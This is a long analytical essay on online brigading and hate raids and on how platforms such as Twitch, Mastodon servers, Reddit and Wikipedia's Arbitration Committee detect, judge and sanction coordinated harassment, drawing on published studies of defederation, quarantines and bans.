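A volunteer can't ban 32 accounts in 16 seconds by hand, so streamers and their supporters automated the defence. Some set up a "panic button" that, with a single press, restricted the chat and turned off on-screen alerts. On 14 August 2021, a developer called Sery publicly asked for examples of raid messages. His program, Sery_Bot, soon checked chatters against shared lists of malicious accounts, and later also checked account age and scanned profile pictures for swastikas. Within two months, more than 55,000 channels were using it. Twitch added phone verification only in the later stages of the raids, and released its own version of the panic button, Shield Mode, in late November 2022,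 about 15 months after Sery's request.

Adoption on that scale shows that streamers wanted help, but Han and colleagues didn't measure how many attacks the tools stopped. Their data do give some indication of how much the shared lists covered. They began with a list of about 1.3 million suspected bots, 516 of which had sent messages in the channels they recorded. They then searched for similar messages and found another 1,067 raiding accounts that weren't on the list, so it covered only about a third of the raiders in their data. The list may have worked better than that suggests, because accounts that a channel had already blocked couldn't send messages there for the researchers to record. Still, a list can't include accounts that don't exist yet, and about a quarter of the bots were at most two days old when they first appeared in the data.

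Defenders joined the Discord servers where people planned raids and reported the servers to Discord, until organizers learned to screen new members. In March 2022, streamers from Cozy.tv, a site founded by a white nationalist, organized raids carried out by people rather than bots. These raids were much closer to brigading, and Han and colleagues note that measures against bots probably wouldn't have stopped them.

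The defences had drawbacks for streamers. Twitch lets streamers add tags such as "LGBTQIA+" so that viewers can find them. About 13.5% of raided channels had this tag, against 2.4% of the others, which suggests that attackers were using the tags to choose targets. Some people therefore advised streamers to drop the tags, but doing so also makes a channel harder for friendly viewers to find. Han and colleagues interviewed one streamer who worried that blocking unfamiliar viewers would stop the channel from growing, and another who knew people who had given up streaming because of the distress.

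Streamers also put pressure on Twitch, which was a sensible defence because only the company could fix much of the problem. On 1 September 2021 they organized a one-day boycott, which by one outside estimate reduced activity on the site by up to 15%. An organizer thought it had raised awareness as intended, but another streamer complained that it had made no specific demands.

### Cutting the connection between servers

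The Fediverse is a network of independently run servers, many of them using software called Mastodon, whose users can follow and reply to one another across servers. No single company controls it, so a targeted community has no company to pressure. Each server is run by its own administrators, who are closer to Reddit's moderators than to its employees. They make the server's rules and can discipline only its own accounts. If another server's users are causing trouble, a server's administrators can try to persuade that server's administrators to act. If that fails, they can "defederate", which blocks all communication between the two servers.

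Defederation, like an automatic ban, penalizes people who did not misbehave, because it cuts off everyone on the blocked server. On Mastodon, those users also lose their followers on the server that blocked them. But anyone who objects can in principle move to another server, whereas a Reddit user's history stays with the account across the whole site.

Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024), in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, measured what these blocks do. They checked servers' public block lists daily to find when each block began. From 214 blocks, they selected 258 accounts on blocked servers and 150 on the servers that did the blocking. All had previously replied to somebody on the other side, so each had a connection that the block could break. They paired each account with one that no block had affected, matching on how much the accounts posted, how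 often they replied to people on other servers, and the size of their home servers. They then compared posting during the 91 days before and after the block.

The median number of posts in the weeks immediately before and after gives a first impression:

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts on blocked servers | 18.5 | 13 |
| Their matched accounts | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Accounts on blocking servers | 17 | 13 |
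| Their matched accounts | 15 | 13 |

The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the matched accounts from the change in the affected ones. On the blocked side, the median for affected accounts fell by 5.5 posts, while the median for matched accounts stayed level. The full statistical model, which uses all the weeks, estimates that a block reduced posting by about 21% (plausible range 11% to 31%), from 24.9 to 19.6 posts a week for a typical account.

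Colglazier and colleagues found no clear effect on activity on the blocking side. They take this to mean that a community can cut a connection without losing activity, but 150 accounts are too few to support that conclusion. Their interval runs from a fall of about 22% to a rise of about 7%, so it includes a loss as large as the one they estimated for the blocked side. The result is encouraging, but a larger sample would make it much more useful.

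Automated toxicity scores for each post showed no measurable change on either side. Blocked users apparently didn't become more abusive in revenge, or less abusive. This may be good enough for the targeted community, because it no longer receives the posts. Servers still connected to the blocked one do receive them, so a block protects one community without reducing hostility in the network.

The study also left out accounts that had experienced blocks on more than one day, to keep the effects of different blocks separate. Servers that host persistent raiders probably attract blocks from many other servers over weeks or months, so the study may have excluded many of the worst cases. A server with an organized group of harassers might not respond in the same way.

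The threat of defederation may also influence servers that are never blocked. Unlike a subreddit's moderators, a server's administrators know that if they host raiders, other servers could block theirs and cut off all of their users. Some administrators restrict attacks on outsiders. Hachyderm's *Rule Explainer* forbids users of that Mastodon server to attack other servers from its infrastructure, although this rule is about hacking rather than hostile replies. The study didn't examine whether the threat of a block changes how administrators behave.

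### Where self-defence runs out

The Fediverse shows that communities can manage without a central layer of moderation when each can refuse another's messages. Subreddits can't block each other this way, so a drivers' subreddit that banned every cyclist would still be exposed to votes from the rest of the site.

Streamers cannot prevent the creation of new bots either, so that job falls to Twitch, as another paper on the same attacks, also called *Hate Raids on Twitch* (2023), points out. Han and colleagues suggest that Twitch could have limited how fast people created accounts and made new accounts wait before chatting. Either change would have protected every channel, including those whose owners did not know about Sery_Bot.

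Targeted communities have the advantage of speed, and they know their own regulars. Han and colleagues argue that platforms should consult the volunteers who build these tools and consider paying them. Reddit could also give moderators a more precise tool than any they have now. For example, it could let the drivers' moderators apply Crowd Control for a day only to accounts that had just opened the cyclist's post. The drivers could keep talking, and the person who had been reading quietly for three years could post a first comment.

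## Deciding who is responsible

The raid is probably over by the time an administrator opens the drivers' complaint. She can see that forty accounts with a history in the cycling subreddit left hostile comments under the thread about overtaking, but she cannot tell who is responsible. The commenters may each have acted alone, in anger. The cyclists' moderators may have encouraged them, or noticed and done nothing. The subreddit's members may do this every week. Or someone who wanted to get the cyclists into trouble may have created an account to post the call to vote.

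| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals acted alone | No call to act; visitors found the thread by different routes | Public posts show any open call, but only Reddit can see the routes |
| Moderators encouraged or tolerated it | A moderator approved the post, or left it up after learning of the raid | The source's moderators and Reddit |
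| The community does it habitually | Repeated raids over months, with different people posting the links | Archives have the comments; Reddit has the votes and deleted posts |
| Outsiders posed as members | The account that called for the raid has little history in the source, or shares a device with one of its critics | The history is mostly public; only Reddit has the device data |

More than one row can apply to the same raid. Toleration is particularly hard to prove because it means doing nothing. If the cyclist's post went up at 8 p.m. and was still there the next morning, the moderators may have approved of it, or they may have been asleep and not seen it. But if one of them dismissed a member's report about it at 9 p.m., at least that moderator had seen it.

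The drivers' moderators can improve the evidence by writing to the cyclists' moderators as soon as they find the post. If the post stays up for ten hours after one of the cyclists' moderators has read that message, not knowing about it is no longer a good excuse.

### Six moderators and Reddit's reply

The fullest public account of such a dispute comes from six moderators of Jewish-focused subreddits who asked ADL for help. ADL interviewed them together for 90 minutes on 20 March 2024. They estimated that their subreddits averaged 78,000 subscribers and each received about 1,400 comments a day.

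The moderators described a concerted effort by some subreddits to harass and punish their users, and a sharp rise in antisemitism since Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. People flooded the moderators with false reports, sometimes reporting every comment on a six-month-old post. When hundreds of reports came from several people at once, the moderators had no time to flag them all as abuse.

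They also did not feel able to complain to the moderators of hostile subreddits. They kept a mental list of places where it was safe to report antisemitism, because elsewhere a moderator might tell Reddit that the report was false. One said that Reddit had suspended his account for reports he had made in good faith. This weakens the advice to write to the source community's moderators, at least where relations are already bad. Sending the message through an administrator would be safer, and the administrator could also record when it arrived.

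The moderators also complained about automatic bans. One, who runs a debate subreddit, said another subreddit's moderators had sent his users a message banning them for taking part in a "toxic cesspool".

Reddit's reply, which ADL printed with the report, accepts some of this. The company says it investigated four reports of interference and opened proceedings under its Moderator Code of Conduct where it found violations. It also disabled external cross-posting for the communities that asked, because their moderators believed cross-posts were bringing in brigades.

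The accounts differ most on automatic bans. Reddit agrees that banning people for taking part in Jewish communities would break its rules, but says it found no evidence that this was widespread. It found one community misusing a moderation bot, and calls the incident temporary, small-scale and unintentional.

Both claims could be true. Five or six subreddits could shut out many Jewish users without the practice being widespread on Reddit. But ADL's evidence that large subreddits were involved is weak. It comes from a moderator who had been banned from r/news and r/worldnews, which each have more than 27 million members. He says r/news cited an unspecified rule and r/worldnews accused him of using a second account to evade a ban, which he denies. Either ban may have been unfair, but neither stated reason concerns participation in a Jewish subreddit.

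Reddit also doesn't say how many of the four reports it upheld, which communities were involved or how any of the proceedings ended. It found that the bot's misuse was unintentional, which is a judgement about somebody's state of mind, but gives no reasons. Adding a Jewish subreddit to a ban list by mistake is very different from adding it on purpose, but the bot would ban the same people either way. Reddit may have had messages that showed whether the misuse was intentional.

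An outsider can't check the moderators' account either. ADL withheld their names and subreddits, understandably, because one described a user who hinted at knowing where the moderator lived. But without those names, nobody can search the public archives for the raids. The report also contains no reply from the moderators they accused. The interviewees came forward because they were unhappy, and interviewing them as a group may have reinforced their suspicions as well as jogged their memories.

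The moderators experienced Reddit's complaints process directly, so their account is good evidence that it was failing them. It is weaker evidence about who organized the hostility, because they had to infer this from what reached their subreddits. Reddit was in a much better position to find out, but it has published too little for anyone to assess its conclusion.

### Leaked and private evidence on Wikipedia

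On Wikipedia, volunteers decide the kinds of cases that Reddit leaves to its staff. The Arbitration Committee discusses much of its business in public, so outsiders can often follow the reasoning even when they can't see the evidence.

In 2009 the committee considered the leaked archives of a secret mailing list. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper, reported that the archives allegedly showed long-running collusion among editors of articles about Eastern Europe. The committee suspended the usual stage at which the parties and other editors draft proposals, so the accused had less say than normal. One arbitrator proposed three-month bans for three people and an amnesty for list members who received no other sanction. Another arbitrator proposed banning a fourth person.

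The committee eventually banned two of those four and removed one's administrator status, as The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2010) records. It barred eight other people from editing on particular topics, most of them for six months or a year. Because an amnesty implies wrongdoing, the proposal did not fully clear the list's quieter members, but it would have spared them punishment for what the others did.

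A court might have been warier of a leak. Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2021) describes an international tribunal that refused to admit an incriminating secret recording. It had been made in a woman's home without her consent, and experts could not authenticate the copy without examining the original. Volunteers can't commission that kind of examination, but they can check a leaked mailing list message against other members' inboxes if some members are willing to show them. Every member receives a copy of each message, so a forged one would be missing.

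The committee's later cases about Israel and Palestine relied more on evidence that the public never saw. In January 2024 it ruled that one or more banned editors had been recruiting people to join discussions and make edits that promoted a pro-Israel view. Its notice on Wikipedia's *Arbitration Committee/Noticeboard* lists 15 targeted discussions, so anyone can look up who took part, but the evidence connecting those people to the organizers stayed private.

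The committee found that three editors had "most likely" made edits for a banned editor. It relied on information it had received and on the checkuser tool, which lets a few trusted volunteers see technical data such as IP addresses. It banned two of the editors from the site and the third from the topic.

In November 2024 an editor made the opposite accusation, asking the committee to act against a group that was allegedly using Discord and a mailing list to coordinate pro-Palestinian editing. The public request cited seven items labelled "Private Evidence A" to "G", and the editor admitted to being sure of only three participants' identities. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2024) reports that one editor objected to "public aspersions based on secret denunciations", while another thought that posting the allegations publicly had been wrong but that the committee would still have to deal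 with them. The arbitrators declined the public case and handled the private evidence separately.

This arrangement seems better because a public accusation based on secret evidence harms the accused immediately and gives readers nothing to check. Keeping such evidence private also makes sense because it can reveal who an editor is, and the request alleged that the mailing list's founder had already harassed and exposed people.

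But a private hearing leaves everyone else with only the result, and even the reports of the result disagree. Bri (2024), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, counted one ban and some lesser changes. The Jerusalem Post counted two indefinite bans and three restrictions. (Some of the difference may come from whether a ban from one topic counts as a ban.)

In March 2025 the Jewish Journal, a community newspaper, published a 244-page dossier on the Discord group in *Gaming the Wiki System* (2025). An anonymous sender had emailed the arbitration committee a download link the previous September, but an arbitrator said the committee had never received the dossier. She later explained that the sender had written ten times, and that she had not opened the link for security reasons and had assumed the attachments contained the same material.

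The mistake may not have changed much. A colleague who read the dossier said it consisted of repetitive, blurry images that added little to what the committee already had. In April 2025 the committee banned two more editors, using evidence from outside the Discord group. Only one of them appears in the dossier, according to Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia's Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025).

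Even so, losing track of evidence is worse in a private case than in a public one, because nobody outside can notice that something is missing. The committee had already responded in January 2025 by assigning one arbitrator to acknowledge messages and track unfinished business.

### Inferring coordination from agreement

The day after the committee announced the April bans, it began considering whether to bar two more editors from the topic. It had found no direct evidence that either had coordinated with anyone off the site. The motions, on Wikipedia's *Arbitration/Requests* page, relied on a principle from the 2009 case. Under that principle, if editors repeatedly join the same discussions to support the same view, especially when they have had little earlier involvement, "it is reasonable to presume that they could be coordinating their actions".

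Read literally, this claim is very weak, because almost any group of people who agree *could* be coordinating. It can justify a ban only if it means that they probably are.

The evidence was circumstantial. Both editors had often agreed with the two the committee had just banned. The editor who reported them noted that one had gone from 10 edits in April 2024 to 117 in May, around the time the Discord group introduced its "resident Wikipedia expert". The other had given an opinion in 16 discussions about the conflict and, by the reporting editor's count, had favoured the Palestinian side in every one.

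Sixteen out of sixteen looks damning. But suppose that an ordinary partisan, acting alone, sides with their own camp 95% of the time. The chance of doing so 16 times in a row is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. If a recruit sides with the camp 99% of the time, the chance is about 85%. The record is therefore only about twice as likely to come from a recruit as from an independent partisan. If 5% of the active partisans are recruits, this evidence raises the probability to about 9%. (The percentages are invented, and the sum treats the discussions as independent.)

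The jump in activity is more suggestive, but it has an obvious innocent explanation. Another editor pointed out that the war in Gaza and the news coverage had drawn many people to these articles, or back to them. Comparing the two accounts with everyone else who became active that spring would have helped show whether their jump was unusual.

The reporting editor examined one more account, which started in April 2024 and agreed with some of the suspects in its first three discussions. After that, its positions were mostly independent of theirs. The reporting editor suggested that its owner, if ever in the group, had probably left. The owner could just as well have been an independent person who fit the pattern for a while.

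Both of the accused denied coordinating. One asked how anyone could give evidence of something that didn't exist. The other argued that many editors on both sides overlap just as much, so the same test would ban most people active in the topic. That argument is a strong reply to the voting evidence, but it is less convincing against the combined evidence, which the only arbitrator to have voted for the bans relied on. That arbitrator had first written as if consistently taking one side were itself an offence, then clarified that it was nowhere near enough for a sanction. By 1 May 2025 nobody had voted against the bans, but each needed a majority of six.

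One thing the committee did well was to move the motions, which had started in private, into the open because all the evidence was public. The accused could then see the case against them and answer it point by point.

Coordination matters less when people have visibly broken other rules. In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors from both sides of the same dispute. The Forward's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* describes misconduct such as personal insults, misrepresenting sources and repeatedly undoing one another's changes. Anyone can check these in a page's history, and the committee did not have to work out who had planned what.

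Committee members disagreed even with public evidence. Bri (2025) reports in *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* that they voted 8 to 6 against banning one further editor and adopted a suspended ban that the committee could activate quickly. ADL (2025) welcomed the outcome of the case in a press release, saying it had identified several of the banned editors as part of a bad-faith campaign against its own credibility. ADL is therefore a party to the Wikipedia dispute, which is a reason to seek independent confirmation of what the six Reddit moderators told it a year earlier, though it doesn't refute their account.

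### Planted evidence

Suppose the person who wrote "go and vote this down" in the cycling subreddit was really a driver, who then sent Reddit a screenshot of the comment. A screenshot can't show who owns an account, and someone could also have edited the image or cropped out replies telling the author to stop.

An administrator can investigate in ways the two communities can't. She can check whether the account shares a device or internet address with somebody in the drivers' subreddit, and whether the complaint arrived suspiciously soon after the post. She can look up the original instead of relying on the picture. A new account with no history among cyclists would be suspicious, but many real members also use new accounts when they expect trouble.

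She also has to consider who wrote the post separately from who acted on it. If a driver wrote it and nobody acted on it, the cyclists did nothing. If eighty established cyclists acted on it, they took part in a real raid, whoever wrote the post. Their moderators' responsibility would still depend on what the moderators did when they found out.

Whether the adjudicator knows who supplied the evidence also matters. During the argument about the dossier, one editor asked Wikipedia's committee to distinguish anonymous sources, whom the arbitrators can't identify, from confidential ones, whom they know but do not name. The distinction is useful because arbitrators can ask a confidential source how they got a file and whether they have a grudge, and can take action if the source lied. In the same discussion, an arbitrator told another editor that the committee accepts anonymous information but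 can't accept it blindly, since the sender might be a government agent trying to manipulate Wikipedia.

Claims of a false flag also deserve some suspicion, because any community caught raiding can easily blame an impostor. The claim is fairly credible if the community's moderators removed the post within minutes and reported the account, but much less so if they left it up and raised the idea only after Reddit contacted them.

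### How sure to be

The right standard of proof depends on the consequences of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the accused is responsible, *B* the benefit of acting against someone who is, and *C* the harm of acting against someone who isn't. Acting does more good than harm on average when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that removing the cyclist's link would bring 4 units of benefit if it caused the raid and 1 unit of harm if it didn't. The administrator should remove it if she is more than 1 / 5 = 20% sure that it did. Suppose also that removing the cyclists' moderators would bring 4 units of benefit if they were responsible and 16 units of harm if they were innocent. She should remove them only if she is more than 16 / 20 = 80% sure that they were responsible. She could therefore take down the link that evening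 and leave the moderators in place while she investigates.

The January 2024 ruling used the words "most likely", which seems a rather low standard for an indefinite site-wide ban if it means only that guilt is more probable than innocence. The right to appeal helps, because a mistake does less harm if the committee can quickly reverse it. But an appeal is much less useful to someone who can't see the evidence against them.

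The scale of the damage also affects *B*. The dossier estimated that the Discord group had made 260 edits. During the 2025 dispute, an editor compared this with all 209,432 edits in the topic area over the same period, which puts the group's share at about 0.12%. This suggests that the group had little effect on the topic overall, although a few recruited opinions could still decide an article's title. It doesn't show whether a particular editor was in the group.

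### Holding a whole community responsible

A penalty on the whole cycling subreddit, such as an automatic ban on everyone who comments there, would fall mainly on people who stayed out of the raid. Most of them had no practical way to stop the others. They didn't choose the moderators, and many may never have seen the post.

The case for holding the whole community responsible is stronger when raids continue after warnings, and when different members keep starting them and the regulars applaud. Replacing two or three people probably wouldn't change much in a community like that. The adjudicator should still consider the number of raids relative to the community's size.

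Moderators also need to be judged individually. If one member of a ten-person team approved the cyclist's post while the others were away, the log will show it. Removing all ten would punish nine volunteers for a decision they may have opposed, even if it's easier than reading the log. The nine might share responsibility if they learned about the post later and left it up.

Collective penalties also make planting evidence more attractive. An impostor gains little if Reddit bans only the impostor's account, but if one post can get a whole subreddit banned, someone who hates that subreddit has a good reason to write it.

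### Notice and appeal

In its statement about the Jewish communities, Reddit said it opened proceedings where it had found violations. Taken literally, this means the company reached a conclusion before the accused moderators could reply. The wording may be loose, but the order matters because a moderator might be able to explain, for example, that a bot had removed a post and a colleague had restored it by mistake.

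At a minimum, an adjudicator should tell the accused which posts are in question and what the accused allegedly did, and give them time to answer before imposing a severe penalty. If some evidence has to stay private, the adjudicator can usually describe it in general terms. For example, the adjudicator can say "You asked people on another site to vote in this discussion" without naming the informant, and the accused can still respond that they were asleep that evening.

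Wikipedia's January 2024 ruling allowed each banned editor to appeal immediately and then once every twelve months. Such appeals can succeed. In May 2025 the Arbitration Committee replaced one editor's ban from the whole site with a ban from the Arab-Israeli conflict, according to a later copy of its noticeboard, which doesn't include the original offence. In that case, however, the committee was reconsidering its own decision. An editor's request for an independent investigation of the missed dossier also had to go to the committee, although two arbitrators recused themselves.

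On Reddit, people who complain can also find it hard to learn the outcome of their complaint. One of the six moderators contested a finding that a user had not harassed anyone. He waited a week for an answer and said he never heard the result.

When Reddit removes moderators for interference and they call the charge a pretext, the same secrecy makes it hard to tell who is right. The company may have acted because it disliked their community's politics, or the moderators may have encouraged raids for months. Participants in the study of r/KotakuInAction already suspected Reddit of looking for excuses, and an unexplained removal would strengthen that suspicion. Reddit could publish the offending posts with usernames removed, the dates of its warnings and the moderators' reply. Readers could then see whether the moderators had ignored clear warnings, even if they couldn't check the votes.

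## Choosing a sanction for the source community

Suppose the administrator has established that cyclists raided the drivers' thread and the cyclists' moderators knew about the post and left it up. She now has to decide what to do about the cycling subreddit. A mild sanction may change nothing, but a severe one will affect thousands of people who had no part in the raid.

Reddit lists most of the available sanctions in its report to California. A user who breaks a sitewide rule may first receive a warning, then a three-day suspension, a seven-day suspension and a permanent ban, although some violations bring a permanent ban immediately. Communities that repeatedly break the rules may receive a warning, a restriction such as a quarantine, or a ban. The User Agreement also lets the company remove a moderator "for any reason or no reason".

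| Step | What it should change | When it misfires |
|---|---|---|
| Message to moderators | They learn about the raid and can remove the post | They already know and approve |
| Warning | They expect something worse next time | They don't believe it, or they start preparing to leave |
| Suspension of users | Raiders lose access and others take notice | Hundreds of people each cast one vote, or raiders open new accounts |
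| Removal of moderators | Their replacements enforce the rule | The members wanted the raids |
| Quarantine | Fewer outsiders find the community | The existing members are the ones who raid |
| Ban | Members lose the place where they organize | They regroup elsewhere, and bystanders lose their community |

### The milder steps

A message costs almost nothing and may be enough if the moderators were careless rather than hostile. It also makes any later sanction fairer.

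Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared resources such as water and land, suggested that punishments rising from trivial fines to banishment may work far better than a heavy fine for a first offence (quoted in Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues, *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit*, 2020). But she had in mind people who know a great deal about the offender's circumstances. An administrator who has never visited the cycling subreddit lacks that knowledge and may mistake a running joke for a threat, or a threat for a joke.

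Suspensions fall on the people who took part, but Reddit would have to catch a fair number of them for the threat to work. If one raider in a hundred gets a three-day suspension, the average penalty for joining a raid is about 43 minutes off Reddit, which won't deter anybody who is enjoying the raid. Suspending the person who wrote "go and vote this down" makes more sense, since that one suspension removes the person who might start the next raid.

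Removing moderators is appropriate when they are the reason the raids continue. However, Reddit uses the same power in other disputes, so people may doubt its motives. In June 2023, moderators closed many subreddits to protest new fees on the outside apps they used for moderation. Fortune (2023) reported that the organizers accused Reddit of trying to remove moderators for protesting, while Reddit said it was only enforcing its code of conduct. Moderators removed for interference can now point to that episode, whether or not they interfered.

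There is little evidence about how well removing moderators works. In February 2020, administrators removed several of r/The_Donald's moderators for supporting content that broke the rules, but on the same day they stopped most users from starting new threads. Participation ended within weeks, and nobody can separate the effects of the two measures.

### The ban on r/NoNewNormal

r/NoNewNormal, a subreddit opposed to COVID restrictions, is the best-known case of a ban that Reddit attributed to brigading. In August 2021, Reddit's chief executive said that COVID misinformation wasn't much of a problem on the site, according to Vice. Moderators of other subreddits disagreed. Business Insider's *Reddit banned an anti-vaccine, anti-mask community* (2021) reports that 135 subreddits joined a protest, and that Reddit banned r/NoNewNormal on 1 September, about a week after the remark.

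Reddit's security team wrote that it had found "very clear signals" that the subreddit was the source of around 80 brigades in the previous 30 days. Most had targeted communities with more mainstream views on COVID, or local communities discussing restrictions in their area. The technology site Input quotes the team as adding that the behaviour continued after a warning.

KTVZ, a local television station, points out that misinformation was not the stated ground for the ban. This is easy to miss because the protest was about misinformation and Reddit quarantined 54 other subreddits at the same time. Reddit could have tried to ban the community on that ground under its rule against impersonation, which it had interpreted to cover falsified medical data and faked health advice.

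The press reported the figure of 80 accurately, but Input and KTVZ both quote the same sentence from Reddit, which doesn't define a brigade. The figure is also surprisingly high. It averages about 2.7 a day from a single subreddit, whereas Kumar and colleagues found about 1.5 hostile mobilizations a day across all of Reddit between 2014 and 2017. Reddit may have counted raids that their method couldn't detect, such as those carried out through votes or without a hostile link. It may also have used a much looser definition. Outsiders can't tell what Reddit counted, and 80 floods of abuse would be a much stronger reason for a ban than 80 threads with a few extra downvotes.

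Given the timing, the protest may have determined which communities Reddit investigated. Even if the finding about r/NoNewNormal was correct, a subreddit with less prominent victims could have been raiding just as often without Reddit checking. Reddit is less likely to have been looking for a rule that would let it end the protest. The quarantines are some evidence against that motive, because Reddit could have banned more than one of the communities that angered the protesters.

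According to The Daily Dot, Reddit also promised moderators a new way to report suspected interference, and expected to build the feature within days and then evaluate it. This could help smaller communities that can't organize a protest by 135 subreddits when they are raided.

### What a quarantine changes

A quarantined subreddit disappears from search results, recommendations and r/all, and visitors see a warning page before they can enter. Those who click through can still read and post. Reddit introduced quarantines chiefly for content that is highly offensive or promotes hoaxes, so they're poorly suited to dealing with raids.

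Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied the quarantines of r/TheRedPill, an anti-feminist subreddit, in September 2018 and r/The_Donald in June 2019. They estimated how far activity in the 180 days after each quarantine departed from its trend in the 180 days before. For each quarantined subreddit, they made the same estimate for 100 other subreddits where many of its members posted, to account for changes across Reddit.

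The number of newcomers fell by 79.5% in r/TheRedPill and by 58.2% in r/The_Donald. Posting fell by 52.4% in r/TheRedPill but barely changed in r/The_Donald, rising by 3.7%. The researchers measured hateful language with a list of 1,300 misogynistic terms for r/TheRedPill and 100 racist terms for r/The_Donald, and found no significant change in either community.

The figures for newcomers probably overstate the effect of the quarantines, because newcomers also declined in the comparison subreddits, by an average of 41% in one set and 32% in the other. (The paper's text attaches both averages to r/The_Donald, so it isn't clear which set each belongs to.) r/The_Donald still received 42% of its expected newcomers, while the comparison subreddits received 59% to 68% of theirs, so the drop attributable to the quarantine is more like 29% to 39%. For r/TheRedPill, the same rough calculation gives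 65% to 70%. The true effects could be larger, because the comparison subreddits shared members with the quarantined ones and may have lost newcomers because of the quarantines too.

Quarantining the cyclists' community would do little for the drivers in the short run, even if it greatly reduced the number of newcomers. Existing members carry out the raids, and they could still read the hostile post and follow its link. Over a year or two, a quarantined community might shrink and have fewer people to send on raids, which would help its targets unless the members who remained were also the angriest.

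*Make Reddit Great Again* (Trujillo and Cresci, 2022) is more useful to potential targets because it followed r/The_Donald's core users into other subreddits. After the quarantine, these users left 17.9% fewer comments there than their earlier activity suggested they would have without it, and an automated classifier rated a slightly smaller share of those comments as severely toxic.

Trujillo and Cresci estimate that comments inside r/The_Donald fell by 10.7%, whereas Chandrasekharan and colleagues found a small rise in posting. The results are less contradictory than they look because Chandrasekharan and colleagues measured the immediate shift, while Trujillo and Cresci averaged over 30 weeks. Activity jumped for about two days after the quarantine, partly because members were discussing it, and then declined.

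The restriction of February 2020 had a different effect. Core users started 33.2% fewer threads in other subreddits than predicted, but 9.8% of their comments there were severely toxic, against a predicted 9.5%. The increase remained when Trujillo and Cresci excluded the period of the George Floyd protests, which had made political discussion angrier everywhere.

They describe this as a marked increase in toxicity, but the people on the receiving end see comments rather than percentages. Multiplying the averages gives a rough daily count:

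| Core users' comments outside r/The_Donald | Predicted severely toxic comments a day | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| After the quarantine | 578 | 465 |
| After the restriction | 395 | 381 |

By this count, other communities received about a fifth fewer severely toxic comments after the quarantine and about as many as expected after the restriction. On average, neither intervention increased severe toxicity on the rest of Reddit, though particular subreddits could still have received more. The list of communities where core users were most active changed considerably between the period before the quarantine and the period after the restriction, so some moderators probably encountered these users for the first time.

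### What a ban changes

In 2017, Chandrasekharan and colleagues studied two subreddits that Reddit had banned in 2015: r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, which was openly racist. They built lists of hateful words from the subreddits' posts and compared how often members used those words before and after the ban, with other users as a baseline. According to Trujillo and Cresci's summary of the results, many members stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed used markedly less hate speech. The subreddits they moved to showed no significant increase in hate speech.

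That last result is the most encouraging for communities worried about receiving members of a banned one, but it is an average. Former r/CoonTown members more than doubled their posting in r/The_Donald, which Reddit also banned later. A community that welcomes the newcomers may not record their arrival as a problem, even if the people it targets do.

The largest test came on 29 June 2020, when Reddit banned about 2,000 subreddits under a new policy on hate. Vanian (2020), in *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*, reports that the company banned r/The_Donald for hosting and upvoting more rule-breaking content than average and for antagonizing other communities. The subreddit had already been inactive for weeks.

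*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) examined 15 of the most popular banned subreddits. It looked at 16,828 people who had commented in at least one of them every month from December 2019 to March 2020, and at what they wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. About 15.6% left no comments afterwards. The rest became 6.6% less toxic on average.

A simple before-and-after comparison would also include the effects of anything else that changed in 2020. *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (Cima, Tessa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a baseline of about 17,000 regular users of r/AskReddit, r/worldnews and r/politics. Subtracting the baseline's change reduced the estimated fall in toxicity from 6.6% to 4.1%. The method assumes that both groups would have changed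 in the same way without the ban. That is a strong assumption in the months before an American presidential election, since r/AskReddit and r/The_Donald are not much alike.

Only 1.8% of the baseline group disappeared, so most of the 15.6% of banned-subreddit members who disappeared probably left because of the bans. The evidence that the bans reduced commenting is weaker. People from the banned subreddits wrote 32% fewer comments elsewhere on Reddit after the ban, but the baseline group's comments outside its own three subreddits also fell by 28%.

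This small difference is encouraging because it suggests that members of the banned subreddits did not move their conversations to other parts of Reddit. If they had, their commenting there should have held up better than the baseline's, but it held up slightly worse. However, several of the subreddits had emptied months before the official ban, so the "before" figures may already include some of the displaced conversation.

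About 5% of those who stayed, or roughly 700 people, became more than 70% more toxic. Large percentage increases can be misleading, because someone who had been very polite could double their score with a few rude comments, and some large increases would occur by chance among people who comment rarely. Cima and colleagues also found that these users did not generally become more active or attract more attention, so their impact seems to have been limited. However, 700 people would be more than enough for a brigade if they acted together.

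These results are hard to apply to brigading because the study covered only regulars, who were fewer than one in ten of the 194,000 people who had commented in the 15 subreddits. Kumar and colleagues found that people who joined attacks tended to be less attached to the source community than similar members who stayed out. A study of the most devoted members could therefore miss many of the people who go on raids.

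### Communities that leave the platform

A banned community can set up its own website. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) examines two communities that moved from Reddit to their own sites. Members of r/The_Donald moved to thedonald.win after Reddit restricted their subreddit in February 2020, and members of r/Incels moved to incels.co after Reddit banned theirs in November 2017. The paper compares activity in the 120 days before each move with activity on the new site in the 120 days after it.

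After the moves, average daily posts fell by about 55% among the Trump supporters and 73% among the incels. The number of people posting each day fell by about 65% among the Trump supporters and by even more among the incels. Those who moved posted more than the old average, but only because the most active members were the ones who moved. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the same usernames on both sites, typical activity had fallen by about 43% among the Trump supporters and 31% among the incels.

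Posts on thedonald.win also became more toxic. Among users with at least one toxic post both before and after the move, the toxic share of their posts rose by about 32%. The incels showed no significant change. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that a ban may produce a smaller but more extreme community elsewhere, though they note that they saw this in only one of two cases.

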